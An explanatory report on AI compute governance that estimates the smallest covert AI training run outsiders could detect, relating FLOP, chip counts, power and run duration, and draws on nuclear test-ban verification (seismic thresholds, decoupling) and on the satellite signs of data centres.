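# The smallest AI training run that outsiders could detect

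## How the size of a training run translates into chips, power and time

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model from data. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and draw as much electricity as a small city, so outsiders can find the buildings that house them. A small run could take place in an ordinary office block. This difference matters because several groups have proposed international agreements to ban or restrict the training of the most capable models. If a state broke such an agreement, how large would its training run have to be before others noticed?

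The minimum detectable training run has no single size, since the threshold depends on who is looking, how long the run lasts and how hard the operator tries to hide it. Any estimate requires calculating how many chips a given amount of computation takes, how much power those chips draw and for how long.

### Models, FLOP and chips

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training starts with more or less arbitrary parameters. The chips then process the training data and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

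For language models, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard estimate of that total, which is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total depends on the model and its data, not on the machines used to train it. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed.

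AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations at once. A common yardstick is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can perform 989 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵, on numbers stored in 16 binary digits (bits). Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, units of computing speed equal to one H100. Ordinary devices are far too slow for large training runs. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023.

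AI chips normally sit in data centres, buildings that house many computers and supply them with power and cooling. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images and public records to track 99 AI data centres, ranging from under 50 megawatts (MW) to over 1,000 MW. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a site at the top of that range uses as much electricity as about a million American homes.

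### From chips to FLOP

The computation that a group of chips delivers is

**C = N × peak speed × utilisation × time**

where N is the number of chips and time is in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a run actually uses. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and because hardware breaks. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures on 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B. That is one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, so a site with 10,000 chips could expect one about every five hours. A utilisation of 40% is a common assumption.

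A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has a combined peak speed of 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a training run there would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the total for Llama 3.1-405B.

Meta's figures allow a rough check of the formula. For 16,384 chips at 40% utilization, it gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 54 days, about four fifths of the model's total. At that rate, the full run would take a little over two months. This is accurate enough here because the sites of interest differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

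The number format used in training can change these figures by a factor of two. Chips work faster at lower precision, and an H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed because, as far as outsiders can tell, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The calculations here use the 16-bit speed unless otherwise stated. An operator who trained entirely at 8 bits with the same utilisation would get about twice as much computation from the same chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further reductions.

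### From chips to power

An H100 is a 700-watt chip, but its server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) starts from Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight H100s, or 1.28 kW per chip. Real jobs draw about 80% of the rated power, or roughly 1 kW per chip. This gives the rule in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), 1,000 about 1 MW and 100 about 100 kW. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres down to roughly 10 MW.

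The electricity meter at the edge of the site shows more than that, because cooling takes power too. How much more depends on the building and on the accounting:

- Parshall adds 60% for cooling at small sites, within a range of 30% to 110%. At that rate 10,000 H100s would draw 16 MW.
- For large data centres Epoch AI assumes that the whole facility needs 1.2 times the power of its computing equipment if a big cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise.
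- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which would make 12 MW for 10,000.
- In an estimate of the power needs of all AI chips sold, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else. That gives 17.5 MW.

These figures are more consistent than they seem, because some give the power that computers draw in normal use and others give the capacity that a builder must install. An AI data centre's average draw is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity. So "a 10 MW site" means a site with 10 MW of working computers, and its meter might show anything from 12 to 17 MW.

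The table applies the formula to four sizes of site, at 40% utilisation and with Parshall's allowance for cooling. The smallest site has 16 H100-equivalents. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, would let groups of chips below that size go unregistered. The last column uses 740 days, an estimate of the longest run worth attempting under such an agreement.

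| H100-equivalents | Power of the computers | Power at the meter | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in one year | FLOP in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 16 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.6 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 100 kW | 160 kW | 3.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 16 kW | 26 kW | 5.5 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²³ |

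Even the smallest of these, 16 H100s with their cooling, uses as much power as about 20 American homes, based on Parshall's figure of 1.2 kW for the average household.

### Why no fixed number of FLOP is visible

The table also shows why there is no specific number of FLOP at which a training run becomes visible. Power is a rate, so someone who watches a building's cooling equipment or electrical load learns how fast the chips inside could be working, but nothing directly about how much computation they have done so far. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs a year to reach 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a site ten times its size needs five weeks. The larger site is far easier to find, even though both end up with the same model.

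Electricity records accumulate, so an inspector could in principle work out a customer's total computation from its total energy use. The computers in the worked example use 24 gigawatt-hours. Spread over 1,000 days instead of 100, that is a draw of only 1 MW, and an inspector would need to suspect the customer before adding up its bills.

A threshold in FLOP must therefore specify a duration. If an observer can find every site above 10 MW and none below it, the largest run that escapes notice is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for an operator who allows 100 days, and more than seven times as much for one who allows two years. Given unlimited time, even a tiny site could reach any total, so there is a largest undetectable run only if something limits how long the operator will wait.

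### The limit on patience

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, supply one. Consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much computation as possible by some deadline D. The computation that a dollar buys grows exponentially, at a rate g_H per year, because chips improve. If the developer buys chips at time S and runs them until the deadline, the total is proportional to

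**e^(g_H × S) × (D − S)**

Starting a run later allows the use of better chips but leaves less time for training. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best run length, D − S = 1/g_H. With the 2022 estimate of 0.281 per year for g_H, the rate of hardware improvement, the best length is about three and a half years.

Chips are only one of the things that improve. Better training methods extract more from each operation, and budgets grow, so each gives the developer a further reason to wait. The rates simply add:

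**T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)**

where g_S is the growth rate of software efficiency and g_I that of spending. A run longer than T loses to one that starts later, on better hardware, with better methods and more money.

Rahman evaluates the formula for two scenarios. At recent rates, hardware improves 1.37-fold a year per dollar, training methods improve threefold, and spending on the leading models grows 3.5-fold. The formula uses the natural logarithms of these multipliers (0.31, 1.10 and 1.25) and gives a training length of about four and a half months. At those rates, a developer who starts today and trains for a year ends up with half the effective computation of a rival who waits seven and a half months and trains for the remaining four and a half.

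In the second world, an agreement has slowed the field. After corresponding with the people who drafted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, Rahman assumed growth of 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. Those rates yield 740 days, or about two years.

The more an agreement slows AI progress, the longer a violator can take over a training run, so the site can be smaller, which makes inspection harder. Extending a run from four and a half months to 740 days shrinks the site needed for a given amount of computation by a factor of more than five. The 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that took 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10 MW over 100 days would take about 1,350 H100-equivalents and less than 1.5 MW over 740 days.

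The limit on the length of a training run depends a good deal on the assumptions. If a developer can add new chips in the middle of a run, rising budgets are no longer a reason to delay. For that reason, Epoch AI left rising budgets out of a later update and estimated the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The training times of leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach 8.6 months around 2027. Sevilla and colleagues concede that laboratories do not consciously optimise for deadlines, but they argue that the developers who happen to come close to the best length will produce the most computation-intensive models and the others will fall behind.

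That defence applies to developers in a race, and a state breaking an agreement may not be in one. If it has a fixed stock of hidden chips and cannot safely buy more, it gains nothing by waiting for better chips or bigger budgets, so only software progress remains in the formula. The limit on the length of the run becomes 1/g_S, which is about 11 months if methods improve threefold a year and two and a half years if they improve by 50% a year. Such a state might also care more about having a forbidden model at all than about having it first, and could then train for even longer.

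Rahman points out that each additional month gives whistleblowers and inspectors another chance to expose a secret run, but that a shorter run needs more hardware and more sites, which are also harder to hide. On balance, Rahman expects some violators, including those aiming for the most capable models, to train for as long as the formula allows. Two years is a reasonable working figure for a violator willing to wait, though it isn't a physical limit.

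### Where known models fall on the scale

For comparison, the table below gives estimates for well-known models. Most come from Epoch AI, which in 2025 listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European law imposes extra duties on developers. Rahman gives the totals for GPT-5 (another Epoch AI estimate) and for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer published the number. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest known training run as of Epoch AI's 2026 summary. The last two columns use the conversion formula at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

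| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Days on 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents for a 740-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 130 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 61 | 820 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 110 | 1,500 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 190 | 2,600 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 430 | 5,900 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,330 | 18,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,450 | 20,000 |

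Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The calculation is straightforward when a developer publishes the parameter count and the amount of data, as Meta did for Llama. When a developer publishes neither, Epoch AI often works backwards from the model's test scores. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tried this method on models with known totals. It labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, slightly less than the later estimate for GPT-5, but Epoch AI has since concluded that GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The table probably also omits the largest current training runs, because the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year and companies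 rarely disclose it.

The right-hand column is useful even with errors of that size. An operator who took two years could match GPT-4's training computation with about 820 H100s, which would draw less than 1 MW before cooling. Matching Grok 4's in the same time would take a site of about 20 MW.

At the upper end, Parshall calculates the requirements for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the total for Grok 4. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the run would need about 19,800 H100s running continuously for 740 days. The site would draw 32 MW including cooling, the same as 26,000 homes.

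### How newer chips change the conversion

These figures all assume the H100, which is no longer a new chip. Later designs do more computation per watt, so a training run of a given size and duration needs less power each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* documents this change at one data centre in Nebraska. Google has been adding buildings there since 2024, each with about 79 MW for its computers, and has filled them with successive generations of its own chips.

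| Date | H100-equivalents | Power of the computers | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 510 |
| November 2024 | 88,000 | 158 MW | 560 |
| June 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 |
| January 2028 (projected) | 503,000 | 316 MW | 1,590 |
| July 2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 2,290 |

The averages understate how much computing power the newest buildings get from each megawatt. On these projections, the fifth building adds 401,000 H100-equivalents on the same 79 MW that supported 40,000 in the first, a tenfold gain in a little over four years. At that ratio, 10 MW of computers would provide about 50,000 H100-equivalents and deliver 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, five times the worked example.

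Epoch AI measures power here as installed capacity, and on that basis a megawatt supports only about 690 real H100s. Google's first building was less efficient than that, which makes the gain look larger. Epoch AI also infers which chips a building contains from what the company owned at the time, and the 2028 entries assume two buildings whose construction had not begun in May 2026. Efficiency also varies widely between owners. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* records a site in Virginia with 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 MW, which is roughly half the electricity Omaha used for the same computing power in late 2024.

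A covert operator might not get the full benefit. Parshall notes that the most efficient designs need specialised liquid-cooling equipment, whereas ordinary air conditioning can cool older ones. An air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has the computing power of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kW at the meter, including cooling. That is 1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.6 kW for an H100, which is a far smaller saving than the one at Omaha.

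Estimates of how quickly AI chips become more energy-efficient vary. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time at two years. The institute's newer overview of AI chips also gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies closer to 30%. Scher and Thiergart use 60% a year. The choice matters over the life of a treaty. After five years, a run that needs 10 MW today would need about 2.7 MW at 30% a year, 1.9 MW at 40% and 1 MW at 60%. If a treaty held hardware progress to the 6% a year of Rahman's restricted case, and energy efficiency slowed to the same rate, the run would still need about 7.5 MW.

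## How the smallest detectable nuclear test is defined, and what carries over to AI

As a rule of thumb, satellites can pick out data centres down to about 10 MW. But this rule doesn't specify the odds of missing one, the number of other buildings analysts would flag by mistake, or the effect of a disguise. Specialists in nuclear test monitoring have worked on the same problems since the 1950s and have conventions for handling them.

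The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has never entered into force, but an organisation in Vienna already operates its worldwide monitoring network. A state testing in secret would probably do so underground, where the rock can trap radioactive debris. Monitors look for such tests mainly with seismometers, which record ground motion.

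### From ground noise to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out waves that a seismometer can record thousands of kilometres away. Seismometers are sensitive enough for very small explosions. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic keep the ground moving, and weak waves disappear in that noise. In one standard calculation, a station registers an event only if the event's waves are about three times as strong as the noise.

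The noise varies by place and from minute to minute. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives an example from 9 February 1998, using four groups of seismometers that monitor Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. The noisiest group could detect events there down to about magnitude 2.9, and the quietest down to 2.2. (Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in the strength of the waves.) With all four groups combined, the limit fell to about 1.8. Then a distant earthquake in the Sea of Okhotsk raised the combined limit to 3.1 for about ten minutes.

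A single station gives only a rough idea of where seismic waves came from. Analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reach several stations, so they conventionally require a signal at three or more. Background noise varies and can hide one event but not another of the same magnitude. Seismologists therefore quote the magnitude at which 90% of events would register at three or more stations. In late 2007, when 38 of the 50 planned main stations were sending data to Vienna, that magnitude was 3.8 for the world and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa.

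Governments care about the yield of a test, meaning its energy in tons or kilotons of TNT. The conversion uses a formula that seismologists fitted to past explosions:

**m = A + B × log₁₀(Y)**

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The constant A depends mostly on how well the local rock carries the waves. It is 4.45 for Lop Nor, China's test site, and for the former Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan, but only 4.05 for Nevada. B is 0.75 for tests above about one kiloton, because testers bury larger devices deeper and that weakens the waves. For small tests the National Research Council sets B at 1.0.

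An event of magnitude 3.5 in hard rock at Lop Nor has a yield of about 0.11 kilotons, or 110 tons, since the logarithm of the yield is 3.5 − 4.45 = −0.95. With the Nevada constant, the same magnitude means 280 tons. If B were 0.75 even at this size, the Lop Nor figure would drop to 54 tons. An earlier study, the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), estimated roughly 100 tons for this magnitude. So even when a network's threshold is fairly precise in magnitude, its equivalent in tons can be off by a factor of several.

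With the 2012 constants, the 90% threshold for Asia, Europe and North Africa is 90 tons where seismic waves travel well and 220 tons where they don't. The worldwide thresholds are 220 and 560 tons, respectively. For stations within about 1,600 km, the threshold is near 20 tons, and at Novaya Zemlya it is between 5 and 15 tons.

Records from nearby stations can also reveal tests long after they took place. The Soviet Union held 340 underground tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists documented most of them from afar. When the Soviet Union broke up and the records of stations in Central Asia became available, researchers found 26 explosions that the Western seismologists had missed, most of them below one kiloton.

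The 90% convention suits the people doing the monitoring. A state planning a secret test would want a chance of detection closer to 10%. According to the National Research Council, that means cutting the yield by about a factor of three, from 90 tons to 35 tons in regions where seismic waves travel well. Each further test adds to the risk, so a tester with a 90% chance of hiding one test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three.

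### Detection, identification, attribution and significance

Most detected events are earthquakes. About 21 events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number grows roughly tenfold for each unit down, so a network that can detect magnitude 3 picks up about 200 a day. Identification means picking out the explosions among them. Analysts can rule out many events by their depth, since nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres down. They can rule out others by their seismic waves, because an explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce more sideways shaking.

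With distant stations, an event must be about half a magnitude larger to be identified than to be detected, which means roughly three times the yield. With nearby stations, the two thresholds may be about the same. But seismology alone can't distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a single large charge of chemical explosive at the same depth. To tell them apart, monitors must either detect radioactive gases such as xenon, which can seep out of the ground for weeks, or inspect the site.

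Events are sometimes misidentified. In August 1997 an event of about magnitude 3.5 in the Kara Sea, near Novaya Zemlya, led to media reports of a possible Russian test. Closer analysis showed that it was an earthquake well southeast of the test site. The treaty leaves identification to its member states, and the organisation in Vienna supplies them with data and technical advice.

Attribution means establishing who was responsible for a test. It is fairly easy for underground tests, because a shaft or tunnel remains on some country's territory, and harder for tests at sea, where the tester could use a ship and leave. A state might also test its device on another country's land.

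Finally, governments have to judge whether a test of a given size matters. The National Research Council compared the tests a state could hide with what it could learn from them. The table below simplifies that comparison for states with long testing experience.

| Yield | Prospects of concealment | What an experienced nuclear state could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Good | Safety tests and checks on some simple designs |
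| 1 to 100 tons | Depend strongly on location | Some low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Poor, unless the tester muffles the explosion | Proof tests of compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Very poor | Low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kilotons | None | New strategic weapons |

The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1988 that every seismic network has some yield below which it can't monitor with confidence. People who agree on the seismology can therefore still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable, because that depends on a political judgement that its benefits outweigh the violations that might go unnoticed below that yield.

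### Muffling an explosion

The thresholds so far assume that the tester packs the device tightly into rock, where much of the energy melts and crushes the surroundings and generates strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls flex without breaking. Specialists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is the real yield divided by the yield estimated from the seismic waves.

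The best evidence of how much a cavity muffles a nuclear explosion comes from two American tests in a Mississippi salt dome. The first, Salmon, had a yield of 5.3 kilotons and left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In 1966 the United States set off the second, Sterling, inside that cavity. Sterling had a yield of 380 tons, but its seismic waves were only as strong as those from a normal explosion of about 5.4 tons, a yield about 70 times smaller.

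The National Research Council rejects the extrapolation that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton test. The cavity used to hide a test has to grow in volume in proportion to the yield, and even 1 kiloton needs a sphere about 25 metres in radius, a kilometre underground. A shallower cavity might not contain the explosion, and in much deeper salt an air-filled cavity tends to close up. Blasting such a cavity takes an earlier explosion 14 to 20 times larger than the one it is meant to hide, which monitors would certainly notice. Dissolving the salt with water is quieter, but it takes about seven times the cavity's volume in fresh water, and the builders must then get rid of the brine.

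The Soviet Union tried a larger test in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. It fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity big enough to fully muffle about 3 kilotons. The decoupling factor was only 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the event at magnitude 4.1. Computer models calibrated to Sterling give a factor of 50 to 65 for the same explosion.

Most countries of concern would have to use hard rock, since none of the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites has thick salt. Nobody is known to have decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock. Chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons suggest a decoupling factor of 20 to 40. However, hard rock is full of cracks through which radioactive gas can escape. Decoupling also works less well at the high frequencies that nearby stations record. In one calculation for a 10-kiloton test, the factor falls from 70 at low frequencies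 to about 15 at 10 cycles per second.

The other serious option is to test in a mining area and pass the signal off as a routine blast. Miners fire large charges as a rapid series of small ones, which weakens the seismic waves. A hidden nuclear test could therefore have no more than about a tenth of the blast's yield, which in practice limits the test to between 10 and 50 tons.

### The 1 to 2 kiloton finding

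The National Academy of Sciences began with a detection threshold of about 100 tons and a decoupling factor of 70, which imply that a state could hide a 7-kiloton test. It found this implausible because the tester would have to dig in secret, contain the gas, keep the device from exceeding its planned yield, and keep everyone involved quiet, all at once. The Academy concluded that nobody could reliably hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons.

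That figure is a judgement about a whole monitoring system rather than the result of a formula, and the study acknowledged that the experts had struggled to agree on a single number.

Ten years later the National Research Council lowered the estimate for much of the world. It found that in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a tester would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection to 10%. It considered evasion credible up to a few kilotons worldwide, but no more than a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. The estimate fell because detection had improved, especially through the use of nearby stations, while knowledge of decoupling had barely changed.

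### The dispute over very small tests

Critics of the test ban point out that it forbids explosions that nobody can detect. The clearest example is a hydronuclear test, in which a device releases only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. Remote sensors would probably miss such a test if it took place underground in a strong steel vessel. Even monitors at the site might struggle to distinguish it from the experiments the treaty allows, which involve no self-sustaining chain reaction.

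The treaty also lacks a technical definition of a nuclear explosion. The United States historically classed tests of up to about 2 kg of TNT equivalent as hydronuclear, while Russia set the limit at 100 kg. Soviet scientists carried out about 90 hydronuclear tests, and a former Russian atomic energy minister classed releases below 1 ton as laboratory experiments. The US State Department maintains that all the negotiating powers understood the ban to mean zero yield, but critics fear that a strict reading would bind only the countries that adopt it.

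The National Research Council accepts that monitors can't detect nuclear tests with yields below 1 ton, but it could not identify a significant advantage for a state that conducted them. Developing new strategic weapons outside a country's past experience would require several multi-kiloton tests, which monitors would probably detect.

This reply is strongest for strategic weapons. The council concedes that Russia could use low-yield tests to develop new tactical weapons that could threaten American allies. It considers this tolerable because the United States could respond without resuming its own tests. A country bordering Russia might not find it tolerable.

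Suspicions about China have made the dispute more pressing. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration has been holding quiet talks with Beijing amid doubts that China is complying with the test ban. Rombach and Wirth, in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis from a German foreign policy institute, treat the accusation as unconfirmed. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper, praises China's 30-year testing moratorium as a sign of restraint and reliability.

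The 2012 thresholds give a rough idea of what seismology could detect at Lop Nor. A decoupled test there would have to be in hard rock, so a 200-ton explosion would produce the seismic signal of a 5 to 10-ton one, or magnitude 2.15 to 2.45. Regional networks would more likely than not miss it, since they have about a 10% chance of detecting magnitude 2.2 and a 90% chance at 2.8. The Vienna organisation's main network would almost certainly miss it, since its chance of detection reaches 10% only at magnitude 3.0. A decoupled 1-kiloton test would produce magnitude 2.85 to 3.15, which the regional networks would very probably detect.

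Detecting no signal would be good evidence against a Chinese test of a kiloton or more, but very weak evidence against one of 200 tons. A faint signal wouldn't be conclusive either, because it could come from one of the region's natural earthquakes.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled explosion, the type of test that China is accused of conducting.

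### Defining the minimum detectable training run

A threshold for AI training must specify the same kinds of conditions. The minimum detectable training run is the smallest run, measured in FLOP, that a given observer has at least a 90% chance of finding before it ends, with a tolerable number of false alarms. Each threshold applies to a stated duration and degree of concealment. The table compares each condition with its nuclear counterpart.

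| Condition | Nuclear test | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The Vienna network, or one state's own sensors | Another state with satellites, power records and intelligence sources |
| Access | Stations around the world, some inside the suspect country | None inside the suspect country's data centres, unless an agreement grants it |
| What counts as finding it | Signals at three stations, enough for a location | The location of a site and good grounds to suspect undeclared AI chips |
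| Probability | 90% for the monitor, 10% for a cautious evader | The same |
| False alarms | Fewer than about one unresolved event a year | Few enough to investigate every one |
| Duration | A fraction of a second | 100 days for an operator in a hurry, 740 for a patient one |
| Concealment | None, or a stated decoupling factor | None, or a stated disguise |

Under this definition, the observer doesn't have to prove that the chips are training a model. Identifying what the chips are used for is a separate problem, and it may be much harder than finding the building.

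An observer can convert a power threshold and a duration into a threshold in FLOP, much as seismologists convert a magnitude into a yield. If the observer's 90% threshold is 10 MW of H100s, the minimum detectable run is the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP calculated earlier for 100 days, or 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 740 days. The computation that each megawatt delivers resembles A in the seismic formula, because it depends on conditions that an outsider may not know. Assuming Kazakhstan's rock instead of Nevada's changes the estimated yield of a small test by a factor of 2.5, while replacing H100s with the chips that Google is likely to install in its newest Nebraska building would change the estimated computation by a factor of about five.

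The size threshold also depends on the chosen probability of detection. An operator who will accept only a 10% chance of exposure has to build something smaller than 10 MW. If the seismic ratio of three applied, the safe size would be about 3 MW. The true ratio could be quite different, because it depends on how quickly the signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks.

False alarms affect the size of the smallest detectable training run. Suppose that 5,000 buildings in a country draw as much power as a 1 MW data centre and that one of them houses a secret training run. A method that flags 90% of secret sites and only 1% of other buildings would still produce about 50 false alarms. Inspectors with a right of access could visit all the flagged buildings. A government that relied on satellites and spies could hardly make 50 false accusations to find one violator, so it would need stronger evidence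 before acting, which raises the detection threshold. Fewer buildings draw 10 MW or more, so the same method would produce fewer false alarms at that scale.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the nuclear experience carries over directly to AI. Thresholds fall when observers get closer, as the 26 missed Soviet tests show. A cautious violator will stay well below the official threshold. The Azgir test also suggests that a disguise may not work equally well at every size. A method that hides 1 MW of computers in an office block may fail at 50 MW.

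The biggest physical difference between a nuclear test and a training run is how quickly they release energy. Computers drawing 10 MW for 100 days use 24 gigawatt-hours, all of which ends up as heat. That is about as much energy as 20 kilotons of TNT, more than the estimated 13 kilotons of the Hiroshima bomb. Any seismic network would detect a normal 20-kiloton underground explosion, because the energy is released in an instant. The training run releases the same energy over 100 days, so its heat looks like that of a medium-sized factory.

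But a longer run also gives the observer more chances to detect it. If an observer had a 10% chance of finding a site in any one month, independent of the other months, the chance of finding it would reach 29% after 100 days and 92% after 740. With real surveillance the odds wouldn't rise that quickly, since a second photograph of the same plain roof adds little to the first. The calculation fits defectors and accidental leaks better, because each month brings new opportunities for both.

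Training also lacks a clear signature. An explosion's seismic waves differ from an earthquake's, and nuclear fission produces xenon isotopes in known proportions. But AI chips use electricity and give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. An observer who finds a large undeclared data centre might therefore be unable to tell what it is for. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring states to declare every large group of AI chips, whatever its use, so that failing to declare one would itself be a violation.

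Calibration is another weak point. Seismologists could fit their formulas to explosions of known yield and use the Sterling explosion to test decoupling. For AI, analysts can check their estimates for ordinary, declared data centres against the owners' figures. An equivalent of Sterling would be for a government to build a disguised data centre and challenge analysts to find it.

Missing one violation could also matter more for AI. A nuclear test gives a country confidence in a weapon, though the National Research Council notes that one with enough plutonium or enriched uranium could build a simple bomb without testing. But a state developing a new strategic weapon would need several tests and would risk exposure each time. A training run creates the model itself, so one undetected run could be enough.

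Finally, the yield that a weapons designer needs has stayed roughly constant. In 2012, a state that wanted new thermonuclear weapons still needed tests of several kilotons, as it had decades before. Regional stations had cut the detection threshold about tenfold over the preceding 20 years, so those tests had become easier to detect. With AI, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability each year, so an observer whose threshold stayed the same would miss increasingly capable training runs.

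## Physical signs of an AI data centre and the size at which they fade

The 10 MW threshold assumes that the owner does nothing to disguise the building. An example is a state that has agreed to report its AI data centres but leaves an undisguised one off the list. The site needs heavy equipment to bring in electricity and more equipment to remove heat, because almost all the electricity that the computers use turns into heat. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where outsiders can photograph it. They can also look for warm surfaces in infrared images and steady demand in electricity records, or listen for fans and compressors. The smaller the site, the more it looks like the ordinary buildings around it.

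### What photographs from space show

Epoch AI uses a combination of three features to tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top and stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of plain boxes beside the building. A nearby substation lowers the voltage of the incoming power. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables.

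An analyst needs sharp satellite images to recognise these signs. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sets the minimum resolution at 50 centimetres per pixel. The small fans on some cooling units become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres per pixel. A large flat-roofed building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

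Any of the three features can be missing from a picture. Substations in China are often indoors, as they can be in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as AI hardware packs more power into the same space.

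Satellites can observe a site without the country's cooperation. Aircraft and drones can capture details of a few centimetres and take pictures from the side, but a state can bar them from its airspace.

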